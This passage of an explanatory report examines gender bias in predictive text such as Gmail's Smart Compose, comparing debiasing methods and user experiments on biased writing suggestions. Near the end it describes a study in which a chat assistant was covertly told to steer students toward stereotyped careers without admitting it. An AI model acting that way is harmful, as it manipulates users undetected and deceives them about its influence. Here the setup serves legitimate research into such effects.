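A pronoun filter leaves the bias in the model and blocks "her" even when the user is writing about a sister. Debiasing changes the model, or the probabilities it produces, so that its suggestions rely less on stereotypes. If that worked well enough, Smart Compose could suggest pronouns again. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they "continue to explore algorithmic approaches", but they did not name any. Other researchers have tried changing the training text, the training objective, the trained model's internal numbers and the probabilities it produces when generating text.

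### Swapping genders in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a second copy of the training text with the genders swapped. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave the method its name. A program looks up each word in a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", and replaces it with its partner. The investor message would produce this pair:

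- Original: I am meeting an investor next week. Do you want to meet him?
- Copy: I am meeting an investor next week. Do you want to meet her?

Suppose 1,000 training sentences about investors contain "him" 600 times and "her" 400 times. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence brings both pronouns to 1,000, so the model's best-fitting prediction is an even split. The model still learns to use "her" for a sister, because all the gendered words in a sentence change together: "My sister lands at six. Can you pick her up?" becomes "My brother lands at six. Can you pick him up?" Biderman and colleagues, by contrast, swapped pronouns in only one direction.

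"Her" has to be swapped for "him" in "I met her" but for "his" in "her office", so Lu and colleagues used part-of-speech labels to tell the two apart. They also tried not to swap words that referred to a named person, such as Queen Elizabeth.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a small recurrent network, the same general type as the one in Smart Compose, with 36,718 training sentences. They compared the probabilities of occupations after "He is a" and "She is a". The grammatical version of the swap reduced the average gap between these probabilities by 46 percent, and a cruder version that swapped every word on the list reduced it by 85 percent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text, rose only from 83.4 to 84.0 with the grammatical version and to 83.6 with the cruder one. The cruder version had an advantage because they built the test sentences with the same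 crude swap. The test also measured how gender affects the predicted occupation, while the email problem is how occupation affects the predicted gender.

Swapping gendered words from a list can produce odd mistakes. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) shows an example in which a woman's "Bachelor of Science" becomes a man's "Spinster of Science". A model trained on such sentences learns the mistakes too.

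This may be one reason why augmentation can harm fluency. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-2 on swapped news text. The share of test items on which it preferred the stereotypical option fell from 63.2 to 57.3 percent, where 50 percent would mean no preference. But the share on which it preferred a meaningful option to a meaningless one also fell, from 77.5 to 69.6 percent. They then had a larger model rewrite the swapped sentences with more context, and discarded the 30 percent whose meaning the smaller model was most uncertain about. With this method, the preference for stereotypical options fell to 56.1 percent, while the preference for meaningful ones fell only to 75.3 percent.

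On a second benchmark, the original GPT-2 had a stereotype score of only 51.5, which indicates almost no bias, although the first benchmark had shown a clear bias in the same model.

A model can also improve mainly on the occupations in its training sentences. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, tested augmentation on BERT, a model that fills in blanks. Before the extra training, the more likely of "he" and "she" was on average about 2.4 times as probable as the other. Afterwards it was about 1.06 times as probable. However, they chose training sentences that mentioned one of the 60 occupations used in the test, which include "nurse" but not "investor". The result therefore does not show how the model would handle "investor".

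Adding a gender-swapped copy of every message would raise Smart Compose's English training set from about 6.4 billion messages to 12.8 billion. Swapping the genders in a random half of the messages would give the same balance without enlarging the training set. Either method would be carried out before launch and would use none of the 60 milliseconds the server has to respond.

### Penalising the gap between "him" and "her"

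A team can also leave the text alone and change what training rewards. Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, added a penalty that grows as the probabilities of paired words move apart. With "him" and "her" as the only pair, the quantity that training tries to minimise is

loss = −log P(actual next word) + λ × |log P(him) − log P(her)|

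The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A little calculus shows its effect. Let f be the share of the more common pronoun in the text, p the probability the model gives it, and z = ln(p / (1 − p)). As z grows, the prediction error changes at the rate p − f and the penalty at the rate λ. The two balance when

p = f − λ

If this would take p below 0.5, the best value is exactly 0.5. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every lean, whatever caused it:

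| Strength of penalty (λ) | "Him" for an investor | "Her" for a nurse | "Her" for the user's sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

A penalty strong enough to remove the stereotype about nurses also makes the model assign nearly equal probabilities to male and female words in a sentence about a sister. Real networks share parameters between sentences, so they would not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the penalty has no term to distinguish stereotypes from facts. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a future version that would penalise only biased uses of gendered words.

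They trained a recurrent network on about 8 million words of Daily Mail articles, with 223 word pairs in the penalty. With λ at 1, the average gap between paired words after an occupation fell from 1.447 to 0.000, while perplexity rose from 117.8 to 121.0. Augmentation on the same text reduced the gap only to 0.703. With both methods, the gap was zero and perplexity was 118.0, almost the same as the original 117.8.

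The penalty directly minimises the quantity that this test measures, which makes the zero less impressive. Qian and colleagues also had the models write 10,000 documents and measured how unevenly other words appeared near male and female words. By that measure, the penalty removed 59 percent of the bias.

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, had earlier applied a penalty to the embeddings instead of the predictions. The penalty worked up to a certain strength, after which perplexity rose and the model became unstable. When Qian and colleagues tried it, the bias in the embeddings fell, but the predictions became less fair, with the gap after occupations rising from 1.447 to 1.861.

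### Removing a gender direction from embeddings

The idea of a gender direction comes from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They subtracted the embedding of "he" from that of "she", "man" from "woman", and so on for ten pairs. The differences pointed roughly the same way, and a standard statistical method found the one direction, g, that accounted for most of them. They then removed this direction from every word that should be neutral:

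w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The product w · g measures how far the word w leans towards one gender. The formula subtracts the gender component and rescales the rest to length 1. If an embedding had only two numbers, with gender as the first, "nurse" might go from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component.

An optional further step places both words of a pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", at the same distance from every neutral word. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that this removes a useful difference, since a language model should assign a higher probability to "grandfather a regulation" than to "grandmother a regulation".

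The method did much more damage in an already trained language model. When Lu and colleagues removed the gender direction from the model's embeddings, the occupation gap fell by 72 percent, but perplexity rose from 83 to 1,128. The later layers had adapted to the old embeddings and could not use the new ones. Removing the direction before training avoids this problem, but they found that a program for matching pronouns to people relearned the bias as it trained.

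Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the method also leaves most of the information about gender in place. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations, half male and half female, and used a program to sort their debiased embeddings into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original associations 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original associations of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9 percent of the time, down from 98.3 percent before debiasing.

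After debiasing, neutral words keep their positions relative to one another. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg did not test which pronouns a language model would predict from these embeddings, but their result shows that the embeddings still contain ample information from which a model's later layers could relearn the stereotype.

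### Steering newer models

In newer models, researchers apply the same idea to activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a sentence. This is called activation steering. One version subtracts part of a direction v, of length 1, from the activation h:

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

Steering with α at 1 removes the direction completely. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and engineers can adjust its strength while the model is running. In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), steering a small Qwen model narrowed the gap between the job titles it predicted for people with masculine and feminine names.

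Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies here too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an attempt to switch the gender in Llama 2's internal state. With three standard methods, the model favoured words of the new gender in 81 to 93 percent of cases. But a newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender from the altered state 89 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before the change. The switch itself may leave a trace that reveals the original gender, which would explain the rise. The paper's own method reduced recovery to 63 percent but also removed some information about the person's profession.

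Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, use trial and error to find the best adjustments. Their system loses a point whenever the model's answer about an occupation goes the way the model currently leans, and gains a point when it goes the other way. This pushes the model towards equal odds for each occupation separately. Their measure of bias is

bias = average over occupations of |share of pro-stereotypical answers − share of anti-stereotypical answers|

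The absolute value matters because positive and negative scores can cancel out in a plain average. A model that favored men as both doctors and nurses would follow one stereotype and reverse another, so its average could be zero.

Their language test asked whom a pronoun referred to in ambiguous sentences about two people with different occupations. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering cut the bias from 60.4 to 5.9 percent. But on questions with a clear answer, the rate of "don't know" responses rose from 13.6 to 45.6 percent. The model was nearly always right when it answered, but the share of all clear questions it got right fell from about 76 to 54 percent. The trade-off varied by model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a bias of 6.6 percent, while its "don't know" rate rose only from 10.9 to 17.9 percent. In a small Llama model, the "don't know" rate hardly changed, but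 the bias remained at 26.9 percent.

### When a lower score means fewer answers

A model that declines more questions can look less biased without changing its preferences. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, traced this problem to the formula behind a popular benchmark called BBQ. Some of its questions describe two people but do not give enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer is "unknown". The score for these questions is

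score = share of questions answered with a person × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

If the first factor falls, the whole score moves towards zero, even if every remaining answer is as stereotyped as before.

Li and colleagues steered a Qwen model and tested it on 11 categories of bias. The bias score fell in all 11 on ambiguous questions, but in only eight on questions with a clear answer, where the score ignores "unknown" responses. On ambiguous questions about gender identity, how often the model chose a person dropped from 60.6 to 35.9 percent, and the score fell from 0.078 to 0.006. Choosing a person less often would by itself have reduced the score to 0.046, which accounts for somewhat less than half of the improvement. In a small Llama model, steering changed the preferences in all six categories tested but in most of them barely affected how often it chose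 a person, so the effect depends on the model.

Showing no suggestion is often acceptable for a phrase suggestion system, and Google's filter works this way. But a developer who reports a lower bias score should also report coverage, because a system that showed no suggestions would have a perfect score.

### Keeping facts about gender

A debiased model should treat "The salesperson laughed because" and "The king laughed because" differently. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, measured both kinds of gender information. They recorded the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after many such openings, and fitted the equation

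P(he) − P(she) = aₛ × stereotype + a_f × factual gender + b

The first two terms use ratings of each word from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The number aₛ measures how strongly stereotypes affect the pronoun, and a_f measures how strongly facts affect it. An ideal method would reduce aₛ to zero without changing a_f.

| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Effect of stereotypes (aₛ) | Effect of factual gender (a_f) |
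|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Earlier editing method | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| Dual method | 0.140 | 0.209 |

The earlier method edits the model's parameters to break the link between professions and pronouns. It removed about three-quarters of both the stereotype effect and the factual effect, and a model edited this way is more likely to follow "my mother" with "he". The dual method also uses pairs such as "king" and "queen", and leaves unchanged the parts of the model's internal state that mainly carry factual gender. It kept 63 percent of the factual effect but also 53 percent of the stereotype effect.

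This trade-off is especially awkward for Smart Compose. The best reason to replace the filter with debiasing is to let the system suggest "her" again when the user is writing about a sister or someone they have already called "she", but several of these methods weaken those predictions.

### Adjusting probabilities as the model writes

A server could also leave the model as it is and redistribute the probability of the pronouns at each step of the beam search:

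P_new(him) = s × [P(him) + P(her)]

P_new(her) = (1 − s) × [P(him) + P(her)]

The engineers choose s, the share of the two pronouns' combined probability that goes to "him". In the earlier example, the combined probability was 0.80 after both "investor" and "nurse", so setting s to 0.5 gives each pronoun 0.40 in both messages. The rule takes almost no computing time, but it would give "him" the same share in a message about a sister.

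A server could reduce the occupation bias by running the model a second time with "investor" replaced by "person" and using the relative probabilities of the pronouns from that run. In a message about a sister, "her" would still be more likely than "him". This is only a sketch, and it would roughly double the computation and leave any general preference for "him" in place.

Another approach is to describe the problem to the model in words. Parihar and colleagues compare their method with Self-Debias, which takes a written description of unwanted behaviour and lowers the probability of text that fits it. A simple instruction in the prompt has less effect than steering. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, such an instruction reduced the bias of the smaller Qwen model from 60.4 to 50.7 percent. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that the direction of occupational bias stayed the same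 across several ways of prompting Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models.

Because Gmail shows only the top candidate, even a large improvement in the probabilities may not change what users see. If debiasing lowered the probability of "her" for a nurse from 95% to 51%, a benchmark would show a large reduction in bias, but every user would still see "her".

With a debiased model, the triggering threshold could help limit pronoun suggestions to cases where the message indicates the person's gender. In the earlier example, the question "you want to meet him?" scores −0.46 with an even split and would score −0.34 with a 99 to 1 split, as for a sister. A threshold of −0.44 would hide the pronoun for both the investor and the nurse but still allow it for the sister. However, the gap of 0.12 between the two scores is too small to make this reliable.

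Debiasing the general model does not affect the personal model, which reflects the user's own mail. When the general model gives the pronouns equal probability, even a slight pattern in that mail determines which one is suggested.

### Which split should the model aim for?

Most of these methods aim for equal odds, which is only one possible target. The table compares the options for 100 emails about investors and 100 about nurses, assuming that 60 of the investors are men and 90 of the nurses are women. The figure for nurses is in line with the US figure for the profession.

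| Target | Investor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds, pronoun picked at random | 50 wrong | 50 wrong |
| Labour statistics, likelier pronoun shown | always "him", 40 wrong | always "her", 10 wrong |
| Labour statistics, pronoun picked in proportion | 48 wrong | 18 wrong |
| Singular "they" | "them" | "them" |
| No guess | "you want to meet" | "you want to meet" |

Giving male and female pronouns equal odds makes sense for invented characters. If a model writes a thousand stories about nurses, making half of the nurses men misgenders nobody. But an email usually mentions a real person, and suggesting "him" and "her" equally often for nurses would cause five times as many mistakes as always suggesting "her".

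Matching the model to labour statistics produces fewer mistakes, but users would still see biased suggestions. A model that gives "her" a probability of 95 percent after "nurse" exaggerates the true share, but correcting it to 90 percent would not change any suggestions, because "her" would still be the most likely pronoun. The engineers would also have to choose which country and year the statistics come from.

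Singular "they" avoids guessing a person's gender, and in some newer models it is already the most likely pronoun for certain jobs. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for each occupation in ten open models. In most of them it was "he" for most of the jobs, but in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters it was "they" for accountants, architects and carpenters. In the same model it was "she" for cashiers, so a model that favors "they" for some jobs can still reproduce stereotypes for others. In email, "Do you want to meet them?" could also seem to refer to several people, and it may sound distant if both writer and reader know the investor well.

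If a message gives a person's gender, the system should use that gender. Otherwise, making no guess is the most defensible target, because no adjustment to the model can supply a fact missing from the text. A single numerical target for every sentence cannot cover both cases, so a developer would need to test the two kinds of message separately, as Limisiewicz and colleagues did.

### Showing both pronouns

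Offering several options leaves the choice to the user and does not require an unbiased model. For example, the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor" because the pronoun "o" is not gendered. A translation program that gives only one English version will tend to pick the stereotypical one. Since December 2018, Google Translate has shown both a feminine and a masculine translation for some sentences of this kind.

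Other systems create the alternatives from a program's finished output. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes one such method, tested on Arabic, that finds the gendered phrases and offers versions with the other gender.

In the investor example, Smart Compose's beam search already finds both "you want to meet him?" and "you want to meet her?", with scores of −0.43 and −0.49, so Gmail could show both if the threshold were −0.50. With the same threshold, users would see only the stereotypical "her" for the nurse, because the version with "him" scores −0.84. Gmail could add the missing pronoun regardless of its score, but then it would also offer "him" for the user's sister, unless it could detect that the message had already established the person's gender.

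Offering several options is also less useful to someone writing an email than to someone using Google Translate. People often translate into a language they read poorly, so they may not notice that the program has added a gender that the original didn't specify. Showing two translations reveals the ambiguity and lets them pick the right one. An email writer usually knows the investor and can type the pronoun without help.

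A menu of pronouns in Smart Compose would save very little typing. Picking from it takes at least one key press, so it saves at most four of the five characters in " him?". The user also has to read the options, which would need to include "them" to be fair. Smart Compose shows its suggestion in the line of text so that the user can take it or ignore it without stopping, and a menu would interrupt that. Offering several options would work much better on a phone keyboard, which has three slots for suggestions.

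The case for offering several options is stronger in Spanish, where gender can affect most of the phrase. A user who has typed "Mañana viene" could choose between "la nueva enfermera" and "el nuevo enfermero" and save more than a dozen characters either way. For words that mark the writer's own gender, such as "obrigado" and "obrigada" in Portuguese, Gmail could let the user choose once and save the choice.

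## What people write with biased, reversed or no suggestions

A suggestion affects an email only if the writer accepts it or picks up an idea from it. The effect of a pronoun filter therefore depends on what people write when the system suggests no pronoun. In April 2026, researchers presented two experiments at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Both used writing tools that they could bias in either direction. One tested suggestions about the gender of invented characters, and the other tested suggestions about the personality of a job candidate whose gender was clear.

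### Seven stories on a phone keyboard

For the first experiment, Baumler and Daumé recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed the stories of the 414 who finished and passed an attention check. Everyone wrote on their own smartphone, using a keyboard the researchers built to resemble an ordinary one. The keyboard suggested up to three next words to 340 people and none to the other 74.

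Each person continued seven story openings, adding at least 100 characters to each. Four openings let the writer decide the gender of a doctor, a new president, a detective's partner or the person someone was about to marry. The doctor opening was "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". The other three, about a student, a teacher and a speaker at a town hall meeting, already gave the character's gender through a name or title. In those, the suggestions varied a trait, such as how competitive the student was.

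The suggestions came from Llama 2, an open language model. The researchers instructed it to steer each story, for example towards a male doctor (pro-stereotypical) or a female one (anti-stereotypical). The same person got pro-stereotypical suggestions in some stories and anti-stereotypical ones in others, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess.

A larger model then labelled each character's gender from pronouns, names and similar clues. Ten graduate students checked a sample, and their agreement with the model on gender was 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

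### Writers' own stereotypes

The last column of the table shows how many male characters people wrote for each female one. Baumler and Daumé published these ratios, and the counts can be calculated from them and the accompanying test statistics.

| Character | Suggestions | Stories | Male | Female | Gender not given | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | None | 73 | 19 | 3 | 51 | 6.33 |
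| Doctor | Pro-stereotypical | 159 | 68 | 9 | 82 | 7.56 |
| Doctor | Anti-stereotypical | 175 | 43 | 35 | 97 | 1.23 |
| President | None | 74 | 44 | 3 | 27 | 14.67 |
| President | Pro-stereotypical | 176 | 103 | 3 | 70 | 34.33 |
| President | Anti-stereotypical | 162 | 57 | 24 | 81 | 2.38 |
| Detective | None | 73 | 58 | 9 | 6 | 6.44 |
| Detective | Pro-stereotypical | 171 | 144 | 14 | 13 | 10.29 |
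| Detective | Anti-stereotypical | 163 | 85 | 62 | 16 | 1.37 |

Without suggestions from a language model, people wrote about more than six male doctors for every female doctor, and almost fifteen male presidents for every female president. Anti-stereotypical suggestions greatly reduced this imbalance, but men remained in the majority even when the keyboard suggested only women. In the wedding stories, a bride called Sherry married a man 5.67 times as often as a woman when there were no suggestions, and 1.44 times as often when the keyboard suggested a female partner.

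Pro-stereotypical suggestions, by contrast, did not significantly change the share of male or female characters in any of these stories. The male-to-female ratio for presidents rose from 14.67 to 34.33, but each ratio is based on only three women. A fourth female president in the pro-stereotypical group would have lowered its ratio to about 26.

The doctor stories come closest to an exception. People who saw no suggestions usually left the doctor's gender out, and 26 percent of their stories had a male doctor, compared with 43 percent of stories written with pro-stereotypical suggestions. After a correction for the many comparisons in the study, the p value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the suggestions had no effect) was 0.052, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

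The ratios don't show this change because the share of female doctors also rose slightly, from 4 to 6 percent. If the effect is real, the suggestions mostly led people to write "he" where they would otherwise have written about a doctor of no stated gender. Anti-stereotypical suggestions seem to have worked similarly. They raised the share of stories with a female doctor to 20 percent and barely changed the share with a male one.

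### Why suggesting more women is not enough

In the doctor, president and detective stories, writers were significantly more likely to reject a suggested word that would have made the character a woman than one that would have made the character a man. The difference was largest for detectives and smallest for doctors.

A writer could also accept the suggested gender but reject the rest of the character. In some president stories, the suggestions were meant to describe a threatening woman. They led people to write more female presidents, but the additional ones were benevolent. Of the 412 president stories, only 22 had a threatening president of either gender.

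Writers' beliefs about men and women seemed to matter more than their own gender. Baumler and Daumé measured stereotypes indirectly, by asking participants how competent their closest friends considered men and women to be. When the keyboard suggested a female detective, participants who rated women as more competent were more likely to write one than those who rated men as more competent. The participants' own gender made no significant difference.

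Because writers reject some of the women a system suggests, a system that matches the real workforce produces stories that do not. In 2023, 26.3 percent of US detectives were women. Suppose a developer wants the same percentage in the stories. Among stories that gave the partner's gender, women made up 8.9 percent when every suggestion was male and 42.2 percent when every suggestion was female. A straight line between these two points gives

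percentage of women in stories = 8.9 + 33.3 × s

where s is the share of stories in which the system suggests a woman. If s is 0.263, the result is 17.7 percent, well short of the target. To reach 26.3 percent, the system would have to suggest women in 52.2 percent of stories, about twice their share of the profession. An even split of suggestions would give 25.5 percent. No value of s would give an even split in the stories, because the line ends at 42.2.

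The researchers measured only the two ends of this line, so the true relationship could be curved. Each writer saw suggestions of only one gender in each story. A real keyboard might offer "he" and "she" side by side, and Baumler and Daumé suspect people would then choose "she" even less often.

This result complicates the case for debiasing, because people choose which suggestions to keep. Even if a team balanced a model's suggestions perfectly, the finished text could still show a stereotyped pattern.

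### What the stories imply for a pronoun filter

Without a filter, a system that shows only its most probable pronoun would probably suggest "him" for every detective. The closest match in the experiment is the pro-stereotypical group, where women made up 8.9 percent of the detectives whose gender the story gave. In the group without suggestions, they made up 13.4 percent. At face value, removing the suggestions seems to help a little. But even without suggestions, people made 58 of the 67 detectives men.

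A filter keeps the software from adding to a stereotype, but also from countering one. According to the equation, showing no suggestions leads to about as many female detectives as suggesting a woman 14 percent of the time. If the aim is a less stereotyped set of stories, a filter would therefore do worse than a system that suggested women more often than that. For doctors, the break-even point was lower, at 6.4 percent.

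The non-significant results do not prove that biased suggestions are harmless, because the group without suggestions had only 74 people and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The detective's partner was a woman in 12 percent of all stories written without suggestions and in 8 percent of those written with pro-stereotypical ones. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of 4 percentage points to a fall of 12, which would leave no women in the role. The share of men also had little room to increase, since 86 to 94 percent of characters with a stated gender were already male.

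The group without suggestions is also an imperfect stand-in for Gmail users. Google's filter removes only a few pronouns, while these 74 people had no suggestions at all. Another difference is that the experiment suggested single words, while Smart Compose can suggest a whole phrase.

The biggest difference is that the participants were writing fiction. Someone who emails a friend about yesterday's appointment knows which doctor they saw. Baumler and Daumé make this point, and think predictive text is unlikely to change the gender a writer gives to a real doctor.

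The stories are a better guide to emails about people the writer has never met. A manager might write "The new engineer starts on Monday. Can you show" without knowing whether the engineer is a man or a woman. A suggestion of "him around?" could lead the manager to specify a gender they would otherwise have left out, as may have happened with the doctors. For such emails, a filter's main benefit may be that writers leave gender out more often, which a ratio of men to women does not measure.

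The experiment also could not measure how often people accept a wrong pronoun by mistake, because an invented character has no correct pronoun. Google said it feared this error most, and a filter prevents it regardless of what the writer believes about engineers.

People who described their English as elementary overrode fewer suggestions than any other group, so they may depend on suggestions more. If the same is true of email, a biased system would most influence people writing in a language they know poorly.

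### Suggestions about Jennifer and John

The second experiment tested a kind of suggestion that a pronoun filter does not remove. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, recruited 672 people in the United States and showed them the résumés of Jennifer and John, two recent graduates applying for an entry-level job as a financial analyst. Participants then wrote an evaluation of about 150 words for each candidate, without being able to look at the résumés again.

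They wrote with an autocomplete tool powered by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Pressing Tab brought up a few short phrases that continued the sentence. Participants had to do this at least eight times but did not have to accept anything. The phrases about John were always neutral. Those about Jennifer depended on the group:

| Group | Example after a positive opening | Example after a negative opening |
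|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "organized and responsible" | "limited experience" |
| Stereotypical | "social, friendly and approachable" | "hesitant to take the lead" |
| Anti-stereotypical | "confident in financial analysis" | "takes charge too much" |

People accepted 73 percent of the suggestions about Jennifer, and those phrases made up 39 percent of the words in her evaluations. Compared with the neutral group, people who saw anti-stereotypical suggestions used about five more competence-related words and about three fewer warmth-related words in a typical evaluation of Jennifer. People who saw stereotypical suggestions used about five more warmth-related words.

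The participants then rated the candidates, chose one to hire and proposed a salary for each. They also said whom they would trust to lead a difficult project and whom they would enjoy working with. Each group had a little over 220 people.

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Jennifer's salary | John's salary | Gap | Would hire Jennifer | Would enjoy working with Jennifer more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
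| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 | 41.5% | 149 people |
| Stereotypical | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 | 39.7% | 158 people |
| Anti-stereotypical | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 | 44.6% | 126 people |

The differences in hiring were small enough to be due to chance, and John remained the favourite in every group. On leadership, 98 people in the anti-stereotypical group trusted Jennifer more than John, compared with 75 in the stereotypical group. That difference was significant, but the difference between the anti-stereotypical and neutral groups was not.

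### Whether the salary gap closed

Liu and colleagues write that the anti-stereotypical suggestions eliminated the salary gap, but their tests do not establish this. They tested the gap within each group and found a significant difference between Jennifer's and John's salaries in the neutral and stereotypical groups, but not in the anti-stereotypical group. They report no test of whether the gap differed between groups, which the claim requires, because one gap can be significant and another not even when the two are nearly the same size.

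The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test. Dividing each gap by its t statistic gives its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one sample to the next:

neutral group: 984 / 3.18 ≈ 309

anti-stereotypical group: 356 / 1.09 ≈ 327

The gaps differ by $628, with a standard error of √(309² + 327²) ≈ 450, so the t statistic is about 1.4 and the p value is about 0.16. If the suggestions had no effect on the gap, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in six. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the suggestions narrowed the gap.

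There are other reasons for caution. Half of the $628 came from higher offers to Jennifer and half from lower offers to John, even though everyone saw neutral suggestions when writing about John. The gap was smaller with stereotypical suggestions than with neutral ones, which is hard to explain if describing a woman as warm makes people pay her less.

The gap in the neutral group may not be entirely due to gender either. Liu and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally strong, but the candidates had different experience. John had worked on financial data analysis and was treasurer of a student finance club, while Jennifer had supported data entry and had struggled with statistics in her first year. Some people might reasonably have preferred John's experience for a job as a financial analyst. Swapping the names on the two résumés for half of the participants would have separated the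 effect of gender from that of experience, but the paper does not describe doing this.

### Why fewer people wanted to work with Jennifer

With anti-stereotypical suggestions, the number of participants who thought they would enjoy working with Jennifer more than with John fell from 149 to 126, a significant difference. Participants also rated Jennifer as less warm and less friendly.

Liu and colleagues interpret the result as a possible sign of backlash, the tendency to dislike women who behave in ways that people expect of men. Earlier research gives good reason to look for it, but the tool's suggestions could explain the result more simply. When a participant in the anti-stereotypical group began a criticism of Jennifer, the tool could complete it with phrases such as "less approachable in group settings" or "less attuned to others' needs". Someone who accepted such a phrase might well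 expect her to be less pleasant company, even if they didn't mind her confidence. Participants' evaluations also stayed on the screen while they rated the candidates' traits.

Two more groups could help distinguish these explanations. One would see only the positive anti-stereotypical phrases about Jennifer. If people were still less willing to work with her, the negative phrases could not be the reason. The other would see the full set of anti-stereotypical phrases about John. If he became equally unpopular, the cause would be the description rather than a penalty for women.

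The same ambiguity matters to anyone building a tool like this. A developer could rewrite the phrases if they caused the drop. But if the drop was backlash, people would judge women more harshly for being described as competent, and better phrases might not prevent that.

### Why trait words matter when every pronoun is right

Everyone in this experiment knew that Jennifer was a woman, so "she" was always correct. A pronoun filter would have blocked some accurate suggestions and let through every phrase in the table, including "hesitant to take the lead".

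Trait words are also harder to recognise as mistakes than pronouns are, because a wrong pronoun contradicts a fact that the writer or the reader usually knows. "Warm and friendly" may be true of Jennifer, and she might be pleased to read it. The problem appears only across many evaluations, if the software keeps suggesting "friendly" for women and "analytical" for men with similar records.

Such words can affect a decision because employers look for particular traits in particular jobs. One participant hired John and explained that Jennifer was "too kind for this type of industry". This is a single comment from someone who saw only neutral suggestions, but a system that suggested "kind" would have given other people the same argument.

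Some evidence suggests that trait bias can get into text even when nobody asks for it. In the story experiment, Baumler and Daumé told the model to make the speaker at the town hall meeting conservative or liberal, but did not tell it to make men more assertive. Yet in stories written with suggestions, a speaker called Thomas came across as more of a leader, and less of a helper or team member, than one called Rebecca. The difference was not significant in stories written without suggestions, but there were far fewer of those, so the suggestions may not be the cause. In the teacher stories, "Mr. Brown" came across as more of a leader than "Mrs. Brown" both with and without suggestions, although the difference was only marginally significant without them.

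A filter in a system like Smart Compose therefore works best on the bias that is easiest to notice. A user who sees "him" suggested after a sentence about a female investor can object to it, but has no obvious reason to object to "supportive" after "Jennifer is".

### Why the two experiments had different effects

Anti-stereotypical suggestions changed the text in both experiments, but writers resisted them more in the stories. They rejected suggestions of women more often than suggestions of men. The people evaluating Jennifer accepted suggestions at about the same rate whether or not they were stereotypical.

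This may be because the stories required a more noticeable choice. Someone who imagines the president as a man has to abandon that picture to accept "she". A writer can accept "analytical" for Jennifer while still thinking of her as friendly, and nothing on her résumé contradicts it. The participants describing Jennifer were also writing from memory, so they may have welcomed a ready-made phrase. They had to look at suggestions at least eight times, while people using the phone keyboard could ignore the three words above the keys.

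The length of the suggestions probably also mattered. The phone keyboard offered one word at a time, while the evaluation tool offered phrases. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

The two experiments also used different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared biased suggestions with neutral ones, and had no group that wrote without suggestions. Their neutral group is in one respect closer to people using Gmail with its filter, because they still got suggestions. But the researchers chose the neutral phrases in advance, which goes much further than deleting a few pronouns.

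A third experiment did find an effect of pro-stereotypical help. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone. Others used a chat assistant that the researchers had instructed either to ignore gender or to favour stereotypical careers without admitting it.

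Of the 42 students who used the biased assistant, 71 percent recommended a job held mostly by people of the graduate's gender, compared with 45 percent of those who wrote alone. None of the 42 reported noticing anything unusual. They also described women as independent or ambitious less often than students who wrote alone did, but described men this way about as often. The average share of such sentences was 12 percentage points higher for men than for women when students wrote alone, and 24 points higher with the biased assistant. However, a rough calculation like the one for the salaries gives a p value of about 0.09 for the difference between these two gaps, so the result for careers is clearer.

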